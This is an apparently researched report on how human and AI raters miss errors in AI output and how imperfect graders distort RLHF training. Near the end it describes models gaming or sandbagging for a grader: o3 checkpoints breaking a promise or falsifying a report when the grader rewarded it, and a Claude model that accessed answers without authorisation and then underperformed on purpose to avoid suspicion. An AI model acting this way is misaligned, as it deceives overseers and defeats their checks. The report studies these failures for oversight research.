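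Two readers with the same narrow task also leave many unexpected findings unreported. If each has a 66% chance of missing the breast mass on a lung scan, both will miss it 44% of the time even if their errors are independent. Giving the second reader a different task would probably help more than having both search the lungs.

*Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, from Norway's screening programme, distinguishes cancers that radiologists never noticed from those they noticed but did not consider suspicious enough to call the woman back. The second kind of mistake can also happen at a consensus meeting, where radiologists may dismiss a correct suspicion after discussing it. Discussion helped the biopsy panel because its members could confirm the tiny invasive cancer on the slide. Radiologists may be unable to confirm that a faint shadow on a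 mammogram is cancer until the woman returns for more tests, which she won't do if the meeting decides that the shadow is harmless.

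## What a given detection rate does to a training signal

The *BMJ*'s reviewers reported 29% of the major errors in their first test paper. Suppose that raters of AI answers detect serious errors at the same rate. If their misses are random, a developer can still train a good model, because many comparisons together can show even a weak preference for sound answers. If most raters miss the same errors, adding comparisons or raters hardly helps, and training can make those errors more common. The 29% is only an example, and the other numbers in the calculations are invented unless they come from a named study.

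### One rater and two answers

A lawyer compares a sound answer about the deadline for an appeal with an answer that gives the wrong date. With probability d, the detection rate, the lawyer notices the error and prefers the sound answer. Otherwise the lawyer sees nothing to choose between them and guesses. The sound answer therefore wins with probability

d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

A rater who catches 29% of errors (d = 0.29) and otherwise guesses will prefer a sound answer to a flawed one 64.5% of the time. One such judgment is weak evidence, but a majority of 100 independent ones would favour the sound answers more than 99% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 64.5% preference gives sound answers a score about 0.6 points higher than flawed ones. A rater who caught more errors would widen this gap.

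False alarms weaken the preference. If the lawyer also wrongly faults the sound answer with probability f, and guesses when both answers or neither seem faulty, the lawyer prefers the sound answer with probability (1 + d − f)/2, which depends only on the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the preference for sound answers drops to 54.5%.

The assumption that the lawyer guesses after a miss is more doubtful, because the flawed answer may look better. If the flawed answer wins a share q of the missed cases, and there are no false alarms, the sound answer wins with probability d + (1 − d)(1 − q). This falls below one half when

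q > 0.5 / (1 − d)

or about 70% for d = 0.29. At q = 90%, the sound answer wins only 36% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score flawed answers about 0.6 points higher. Collecting more comparisons would only make that estimate more precise.

The 70% threshold applies to errors that raters detect 29% of the time. For an error that they never detect, d is zero and the threshold is 50%, so even a slight preference for the flawed answer makes the training signal favor that answer.

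### Adding more raters

If one report is enough to reject an answer, three independent raters with a detection rate of 29% find 1 − 0.71³ = 64% of the errors, and five find 82%. But suppose that raters find half of the errors 58% of the time and never find the other half. The average is still 29%, but extra raters add much less:

| Raters | Every error found 29% of the time | Half found 58% of the time, half never |
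|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 46% |
| 5 | 82% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

Without a list of planted errors, the developer would have trouble noticing the second case. The developer could estimate the detection rate from the overlap between two raters' reports, the same method used to estimate how many errors two Swiss chart reviewers both missed. Here the estimate would be 58%, but it would leave out the hidden errors because no rater ever reports one.

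How the developer combines the verdicts also matters. If five independent raters each wrongly fault 5% of sound answers, 23% of sound answers will be faulted at least once. Requiring a majority reduces these false alarms, but a majority would report a given error only 15% of the time, less often than one rater alone.

Majority voting works better for comparisons, as long as each rater is more often right than wrong. If five raters each choose the sound answer 64.5% of the time, the majority will choose it 76% of the time. But if a hidden error makes an answer more attractive, so that each rater prefers the flawed version 70% of the time, a majority of five will prefer it 84% of the time.

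Panels of AI judges show how much independence shared mistakes can remove. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference standard. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In one set of 1,000 items φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, which were worth 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt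 style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Kohli calculated that human annotators were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes depending on the dataset. That is encouraging, but the reference standard was itself a human majority, so errors that most people share don't show up in the figure.

### Training on what passes

Raters' verdicts also change which answers the model produces next. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs contain a serious error. In each round, raters discard the outputs they find faulty, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs like those that passed. The table shows the share of faulty outputs under three assumptions. In the last column, an output with a hidden error also gains 20% in weight each round because raters like it.

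| Round | All errors found 29% of the time | Half found 58%, half never | The same, and hidden errors gain 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 11.4% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 11.2% | 23.8% |

All three columns start with an average detection rate of 29%, but the final share of faulty outputs ranges from 4% to 24%. In the middle column, the visible errors have almost disappeared after five rounds, and nearly 99% of the remaining errors are hidden. In the last column the error rate falls at first, so a developer who measured it after one or two rounds would conclude that training was working.

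The raters' own reports would be even more misleading. In the last column, a rater flags 5.8% of outputs at the start and less than 0.1% after five rounds, although the outputs then contain more errors. The detection rate drops from 29% to 0.3% without any change in the raters. A detection rate measured on ordinary errors is therefore a poor guide to how well raters catch the errors that remain after training. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same point about debates between AI systems with a human judge. Even if people are rarely wrong about the questions they normally get, training can lead the debaters to ask mostly questions that people get wrong.

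The calculation leaves out several things. It assumes that the model reproduces exactly the mix of outputs that passed, makes no new kinds of error, and learns nothing about hidden errors from the visible ones. A real model might learn from corrected dates to be more careful about dates in general, which would reduce both kinds. The 20% gain is also an assumption, but it does not require a strong preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of training on a reward model while penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point:

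new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. With β = 1, a score advantage of 0.18 is enough for a 20% gain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the flawed answer has that advantage when raters prefer it only 55% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues use the formula to explain why models come to agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that training makes an undesirable behaviour more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, the behaviour correlates positively with the weight e^(β × score). A few very highly scored answers that show the behaviour can therefore make it more common, even if such answers score lower on average. The proof also implies that a model will change little if it almost never shows the behaviour at the start. It assumes that training reaches the ideal result, which real training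 only approximates.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, apply the idea to AI systems that do safety research, arguing that training them for human approval will concentrate their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The middle column of the table shows this concentration, which can occur even while the total number of errors falls. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a related result for models repeatedly retrained on data that a checker has filtered. The model gradually moves towards the checker's knowledge. This improves the model if the checker is accurate and degrades it if the checker is strongly biased. The proof covers linear regression, which is much simpler than the AI systems discussed here.

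### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

A learner can still find the right rule when many labels are wrong at random. *Label Noise* (2024) traces the classic result to Angluin and Laird in 1988. If every item is equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever its true label, then the best rule for predicting the noisy labels is also the best rule for predicting the correct ones, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The learner also needs enough labels to find that rule.

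Reward models can similarly learn from labels with many errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels ranked 80% of the answers correctly on RewardBench, a standard test. Accuracy was 72% with 75% random labels and 53% with entirely random labels, close to chance (50%). Shifting the ratings systematically made little difference, so a rater who is too harsh about everything does little harm.

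Most recent experiments use an automatic checker that marks each answer right or wrong, because the experimenter can then decide exactly which mistakes it makes. These papers usually call a miss a "false positive", since the checker has approved a wrong answer. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 10,000 programming problems and randomly altered the checker's verdicts. They describe the checker by a number J, which in this report's terms is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, the same difference as in the lawyer's comparison. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

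| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The checker with a 30% detection rate and no false alarms is close to the hypothetical rater with 29%. The model improved by 1.8 points when trained on this checker's verdicts, less than a quarter of the 8.0 points it gained with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that learning speed is roughly proportional to J, so training with a rater whose J is 0.29 would take about three and a half times as many steps as with a perfect checker. The theory also predicts that training will eventually reach the same accuracy as with a perfect checker as long as J is positive, but the experiment was too short to test that.

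The prediction about final accuracy assumes that the checker's mistakes are random, that the model sometimes produces a right answer at the start of training, and that the developer does not penalise it for moving away from its starting point. Developers who train on human feedback often do apply this penalty. Accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J, so even random mistakes can lower it permanently.

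At the same J, a checker that missed 70% of the wrong programs did worse than one that rejected 70% of the right ones. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in an arithmetic experiment. With total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. If expert raters resemble journal reviewers, their typical mistake is to let an error through, which was the more damaging kind in both comparisons.

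But the order may reverse for a stronger model. According to Rad and colleagues' equations, a model learns faster from the strict checker on problems it usually gets wrong, because the few answers that checker approves are all correct. It learns faster from the lenient checker on problems it gets right more than half the time.

#### How much noise is tolerable

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to program. Each model made a group of attempts at each problem, and the researchers reversed every test result in a random share of the groups. With 20% of the groups reversed, the average score was within one point of the score without noise, although the margin of error allowed a loss of almost three points. A reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction, so with a share p reversed, the average push is 1 − 2p of its normal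 strength, or 60% here. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts did more damage than reversing 10% of whole groups.

Plesner and colleagues drew new reversals each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed once would usually fail the next time. They point out that these controlled tests do not represent a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. When they replaced the program tests with the verdicts of a small language model, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. With a larger model, it was 0.871. The two models differed in the number and kind of mistakes they made, and each result comes from a single run.

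*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and found that tolerance for noise varies widely. In one study, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the checker's verdicts were reversed on 40% of the questions. Without noise, it reached 76%. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when verdicts were reversed on 30% of the questions.

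Some of the impressive results are weak evidence that noisy rewards taught the model anything, because a model can improve even with meaningless rewards. Another Qwen model improved by 21 points when researchers rewarded it at random, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. It may have seen the test questions before, or training may have strengthened habits it already had. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

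### Systematic mistakes can redirect learning

A checker's systematic mistakes depend on something in the answer, so a model can learn to produce whatever causes them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by giving an accurate checker of long decimal sums one flaw at a time.

One checker approved any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic, but it stopped improving early. Another checker approved any answer that contained "python", and the model learned to write what looked like a program and its output, with an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, that model ended with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

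The two words had different effects because they normally appeared in different kinds of answers. Rewarding a common feature makes the model worse if answers with that feature are worse than average, but if they are better than average, the model improves for a while and then stops improving. Bad answers with a rare feature tend to disappear before the model learns to exploit them.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how well the model learned. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, whether too high or too low, and the model's progress stalled. A version that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer mistakes, but the model did worse, probably because this version rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it was wrong about nearly all the right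 answers, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

These flaws were artificial and worked every time, whereas human raters are seldom so consistent. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. An error that raters sometimes notice is therefore less dangerous than one they never notice.

Natural blind spots also do not always grow during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training a model with incomplete program tests raised its training score by 8.4 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 training steps. In another study, researchers trained a model on answer keys that contained its own earlier mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Gupta and Joshi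 conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the mistakes the checker rewards.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that wrong scores barely affect training when the outputs that receive them are very unlikely at the start. They also show that a wrong score can help, for example by keeping a model from getting stuck on mediocre answers. But the first result requires the outputs to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so the guarantee weakens in long runs. The proof also assumes a simplified model with a single question. It doesn't cover hidden errors that already appear in 10% of outputs, as in the five-round example.

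Human raters add a step that automatic checkers don't, because their mistakes affect training through what the reward model learns from them. Random mistakes largely average out over many similar comparisons, but a shared preference for confident answers does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a bias in only some of the raters can survive in a large dataset if they work under the same conditions, though its numbers are illustrative. Existing methods for cleaning noisy labels may not solve the problem. In experiments on simulated robots and similar control tasks, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that these methods had difficulty detecting mistakes that depended on features of the behaviour being judged.

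Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when the chance of a wrong label varies from item to item, noisy labels alone are not enough to learn a reliable rule. The learner also needs some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data. Egashira and colleagues tested how much occasional correct verdicts help by switching between a flawed checker and an accurate one. When the flaw had only stalled progress, using the accurate checker in one training step out of ten fixed most of the damage. When the flaw had caused a collapse, they needed the accurate checker in every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the feature that the flawed checker rewarded and learned to combine it with right answers.

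The five-round example gives a rough idea of how many careful checks a developer would need. Suppose that in each round the developer checks a random share a of the outputs more slowly, for instance by looking up every rule an answer cites, and removes all the faulty ones. Hidden errors that would otherwise gain 20% in weight each round then grow by a factor of 1.2 × (1 − a). To stop them from growing relative to sound outputs, the developer must check at least 0.2/1.2, or one output in six. Fewer checks would be enough if the reward model can learn to recognize the errors from the removed examples.

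## How raters of AI output differ from journal reviewers

The *BMJ*'s reviewers reported 29% of the major errors in their first test paper. They were unpaid and had to read a whole manuscript without seeing the data. Raters of AI answers are paid, often have less than a page to read, and can sometimes run the code or look up the sources. These differences should help them catch more errors. But developers train models to produce what raters approve of, so the errors that remain are likely to be the ones raters miss. In one direct test, doctors who checked AI-written replies to patients fixed only 25–35% of the errors properly.

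### Cheap checking and complete checking

In 2022 Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defended the company's plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe while people check the results. His essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, relies on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", and academic research is one of his examples. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). Yet two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject and, he says, 94% of the time on papers singled out for talks or other special attention.

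Chance explains much of this agreement, since random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have agreed on 65% of papers. Random choices would also have produced the 94% figure, because neither committee singled out the great majority of papers. In about a hundredth of the time a paper took to write, NeurIPS reviewers could therefore recognise an acceptable one better than chance, but they were barely better than chance at picking out the best.

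John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that checking works well enough to delegate such research to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the keyboard, chairs and refrigerator in his house. He expects that close study of almost any of them would reveal faults that make his life worse but that he had never noticed. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects AI-written research to be bad in ways that also go unnoticed. He is arguing against the view, which he attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy.

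Some commenters replied that Wentworth had answered the wrong claim. They said that a chair may have hidden faults, but noticing them can still be easier than building a better chair. Wentworth answered that relative ease is not enough for dangerous systems, because if people can't verify a property that a system needs to be safe, they can't safely delegate the work of making it safe.

The measured detection rates support Leike's view that a brief check can be useful and Wentworth's view that it won't find every problem. Twelve hours of reviewing produce useful information about 1,000 hours of work, but reviewers in the planted-error experiments missed most of the major errors. A quick, incomplete check can be enough for ordinary training if its misses are random. But when a property must never fail, the average detection rate is a poor guide, because a single kind of error that everyone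 overlooks could be enough to cause a failure.

The rates also count against a strong reading of Wentworth's argument. Language models found up to 96% of the planted errors in the *BMJ* papers from the text alone, and beginners given nine specific questions were better than journals' usual reviewers at spotting inadequate reporting. Someone who knew where to look could therefore have caught many of the missed errors. Wentworth distinguishes faults that are not obvious from faults that are merely not salient, and better instructions can help with the second kind.

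Leike has since become more optimistic, but in *Alignment is not solved* he concedes that his team made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success. He suggests making as much alignment research measurable as possible. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also treats some parts of alignment research as easier to evaluate than others.

### Tests with errors in AI outputs

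In an early test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, and asked other contractors to review the code. The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes per answer, and could run the code and consult manuals. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, still caught many more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

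The researchers gave three reasons for the contractors' results. Most importantly, the reviews were short. The contractors also lacked some specialist knowledge, for example of particular software libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The people who inserted the bugs made them hard on purpose, since they had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors would probably have caught a larger share of a typical model's mistakes.

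The study also used mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, and on these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that this is a preference rate, not a detection rate. The sample included only mistakes that an earlier rater had caught, so it can't show how often raters miss natural errors.

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues came closer to everyday work. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and examined how the doctors edited the drafts before sending them, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of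 the 20 doctors did not adequately address the errors, so 25–35% did.

The similarity to the *BMJ* rates is partly a coincidence, because the errors and the task were different. But a doctor who is about to send the message doesn't have the usual excuse for journal reviewers, that they stop after finding a fatal flaw. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. In at least a fifth of cases, then, a doctor edited the draft but didn't fix the error properly. 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

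In *EduPanel*, 12 teaching experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI's scores for videos. *EduPanel* improves on the OpenAI study in one respect, because it also measured false alarms (10%). Several features should have made the errors easy to catch. Each planted score differed from the AI's real score by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video. They also warned the experts that the AI could be wrong. The experts had scored every video themselves before they saw the AI's scores, so they had their own scores to compare.

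However, teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so an expert may have accepted a planted score as reasonable. The 44% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 26 planted errors in 12 videos.

People can catch errors much better when they have a record to check against. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received, and all but the least experienced of six doctors removed them. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a dictated note can compare it with the recording, but a rater judging an answer to an unfamiliar legal question may have nothing to compare it with.

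### More pay and time, less to read

Paying raters and giving them time should raise the detection rate somewhat, though the evidence is weak. OpenAI's contractors had 50 minutes to review code that was usually short, yet they did worse than the models, mainly because their reviews were short. King and Worthington's experts were also paid, and most of their reviews still contained a claim that the manuscript contradicted. Neither study varied pay at random, so unpaid people might have done even worse.

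More time also means more fatigue if the rater has a long queue of answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers over several rounds reported an overwhelming mental load. They relied heavily on superficial signs of quality, such as length, formality and the number of citations, which a model can easily produce even when its answer is wrong.

Short answers should make visible mistakes easier to find, since a rater can give every sentence more attention. They don't help with omissions, because the rater has to think of what is missing. The audit of discharge notes found six omissions in the 50 AI drafts. When six doctors wrote notes for the same cases without AI, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The items may have been unimportant, as the researchers suggest, but the result also means that many doctors would not have noticed the omission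 in an AI draft.

A short text can also be hard to judge. In a Stanford experiment described in the newsletter *AI Sounds Right. That's the Problem*, reviewers who didn't know the source rated AI research ideas above human ones. Then 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the ideas. According to the newsletter, AI ideas now tend to look good as proposals but disappoint when carried out. Reviewers can read a proposal in minutes, but some of its problems appear only when somebody tries it.

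Many AI outputs are no longer short. McAleese and colleagues noted that their code samples were unlike the work of AI agents, which can involve many files. By the time Leike wrote *Alignment is not solved*, an AI agent was writing almost all of his team's research code. Someone reviewing a large program has the same problem as a journal reviewer with a long manuscript.

### Two answers side by side

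A journal reviewer searches one manuscript for anything that might be wrong. A rater who compares two answers to the same question can look first at where they disagree. For example, if the answers give different deadlines for an appeal, at least one must be wrong.

How much it helps a rater to compare two answers depends on why the model makes mistakes. Suppose it gives the wrong court deadline 20% of the time. If the mistakes are random slips, exactly one answer is wrong in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs, and both are wrong in 4%. The rater then sees a correct deadline next to a wrong one in eight out of nine pairs that contain an error. But if the model is always wrong about the same fifth of the courts, both answers are wrong in 20% of pairs, and if it also repeats the same wrong date each time, the rater never sees the two answers disagree.

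Raters who compare two outputs can also use suspicions too weak to report. *EduPanel*'s experts reported 44% of the planted wrong scores as errors, and 10% of the correct ones. If they chose between a correct score and a planted one using only these reports, and guessed when the reports did not distinguish the two, they would prefer the correct score (1 + 0.44 − 0.10)/2 = 67% of the time. The experts had rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and on that scale a correct score received higher agreement than a planted one 77% of the time, counting ties as half. The extra 10 percentage points come from doubts too mild to count as reporting an error.

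However, this calculation compares scores for different videos rather than two answers to one question. Raters who compare whole answers must also weigh style and completeness, so their final choice may not reflect a doubt about accuracy. Comparing two answers probably helps raters find errors when one answer is sound, but it helps little with errors that both answers share.

### Running the code and opening the sources

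Access to evidence should help raters most. John Carlisle, for example, found false data in far more of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* when he had the patient data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected comments from scientists who assessed AI reviews of papers in *Nature* journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had opened the papers' code and found mistakes in it. One said that a human reviewer would not have caught a mistake that, if real, meant the paper's core data were wrong.

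This access only matters if raters use it. OpenAI's contractors could run the code and still missed many bugs, and nobody seems to have opened the dead registry links that got through peer review. Running a program also shows only how it behaves on the inputs the rater tries. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website that takes years to build but little time to test. A rater can quickly check whether the pages load, but not whether an attacker can break in.

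McAleese and colleagues give an example of a bug that an ordinary test would miss. A user asked for a function that opens files only in a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", so it would also open files in "/safedir2". It would correctly open permitted files and refuse most others, so a rater running the code would catch the bug only if they already suspected it.

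Running the code to check it is sometimes dangerous. Leike acknowledged in his 2022 essay that if a program might contain a hidden attack, proving it harmless could be harder than rewriting it.

### Hidden checks and repeated samples

Developers can mix answers with known errors into a rater's work, as English exam boards do with pre-marked scripts. This should encourage raters to pay attention. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Hidden checks may also make raters less likely to miss rare errors, because they make errors more common. If 2% of ordinary answers are faulty and developers replace 5% of the queue with faulty test answers, about 7% of the queue will be faulty.

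Test items may help raters catch only the kinds of errors that developers think to include. If every test item contains an invented reference, raters will learn to look up references but may not get better at spotting an invalid legal argument. It is also unclear how much monitoring helps, since *BMJ* reviewers who knew they were in a study did no better than those who did not know.

Test items have another use that journals lack. An editor has to decide about one manuscript, but a developer can collect thousands of answers from the same model and estimate how often it is wrong, even if raters miss most individual errors. Let q be the share of answers that raters flag, d their detection rate and f their false-alarm rate. Then

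estimated share of faulty answers = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose raters flag 10% of answers, and on test items they detect 30% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound answers. The estimated share of faulty answers is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 20%, twice the share flagged. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about seven percentage points even if the developer knows both rates exactly, and it shrinks as the number of answers grows.

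The formula underestimates the share of faulty answers if raters detect the test errors more often than the model's own errors. If the real detection rate is 15%, the same number of flags would mean 50% of answers are faulty. Sampling is practical. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, doctors rated 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes for four types of error. But their ratings alone could not show how many errors they had missed.

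### Help from another AI

OpenAI's contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. They also deleted some of the nonexistent bugs it reported, so these reviews contained fewer spurious complaints than the model's own, though more than those people wrote alone.

In another part of the study, CriticGPT checked answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who had no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model had reported a problem. The people may also have accepted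 some unjustified criticism. Still, raters had approved answers in which others, once prompted, saw serious faults.

AI help can also lower detection when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

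In *EduPanel*, the experts' average error against the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. However, the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, so the comparison favours ratings influenced by the AI. Whether an assistant helps a rater depends on how often it is right about the cases that the rater would get wrong.

### Training adapts the model to the judge

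Authors also adapt to reviewers. In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a scientific community in which new laboratories copied the methods of those that published most. Careless methods spread even though none of the laboratories set out to cheat. Paper mills, which sell ready-made manuscripts, adapt deliberately. In his 2022 essay, Leike lists paper and citation counts among the measures that researchers have learned to maximise too well.

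Ratings shape a model much faster and more directly than reviewers' decisions shape an author. A researcher who submitted one paper a month for 50 years would receive 600 decisions. According to Leike, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 episodes in which the reward model scored the language model's outputs. An author has to guess what a rejection means and may refuse to change a sound method, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Authors also have reasons besides the reviewer's verdict to care about the truth, such as later attempts to repeat their results, but a model's training may include no test other than the score.

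As in the earlier five-round example, a model can adapt this way without learning anything about raters. But it can also learn about its grader and use what it learns on new tasks, including ones where the grader's preferences conflict with what developers want.

#### A test of who the model tries to please

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe in ordinary tests. If the grader rewards honesty and the developers want it too, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions.

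The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leaders. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leaders wanted single ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code works, so if the first copy uses double marks and the second uses single marks, the model is probably following the grader. The researchers left the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test.

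They expressed the result as a gap in log-odds:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often the model uses double quotation marks when, according to the documents, the grader wants them, and R₂ is how often it uses them when the leaders want them. If R₁ − R₂ is positive, the model follows the grader's preference over the leaders'. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and the leaders. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

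They then tested four stages from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, leaders or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to every preference in the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

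Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke promise: grader rewards completion, leaders want honesty | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty, leaders want completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
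| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who saw only those cases would have considered it trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

These results concern an automatic grader, and the models had not gone through the safety training that developers apply before release. Human raters are less consistent than a program, so their judgements are harder to predict. But in RLHF the language model usually trains against a reward model, which is an automatic grader that imitates raters. If raters consistently overlook some kind of error, the reward model will probably not penalise it, and a language model that tracks the reward model could learn that the error goes unpenalised.

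Reading the model's written reasoning would not reliably reveal such behaviour. In other tests by the same team, o3 models reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The team also cites Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An answer chosen to avoid suspicion is much harder for a checker to catch than an accidental mistake.

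#### Why planted errors understate the problem

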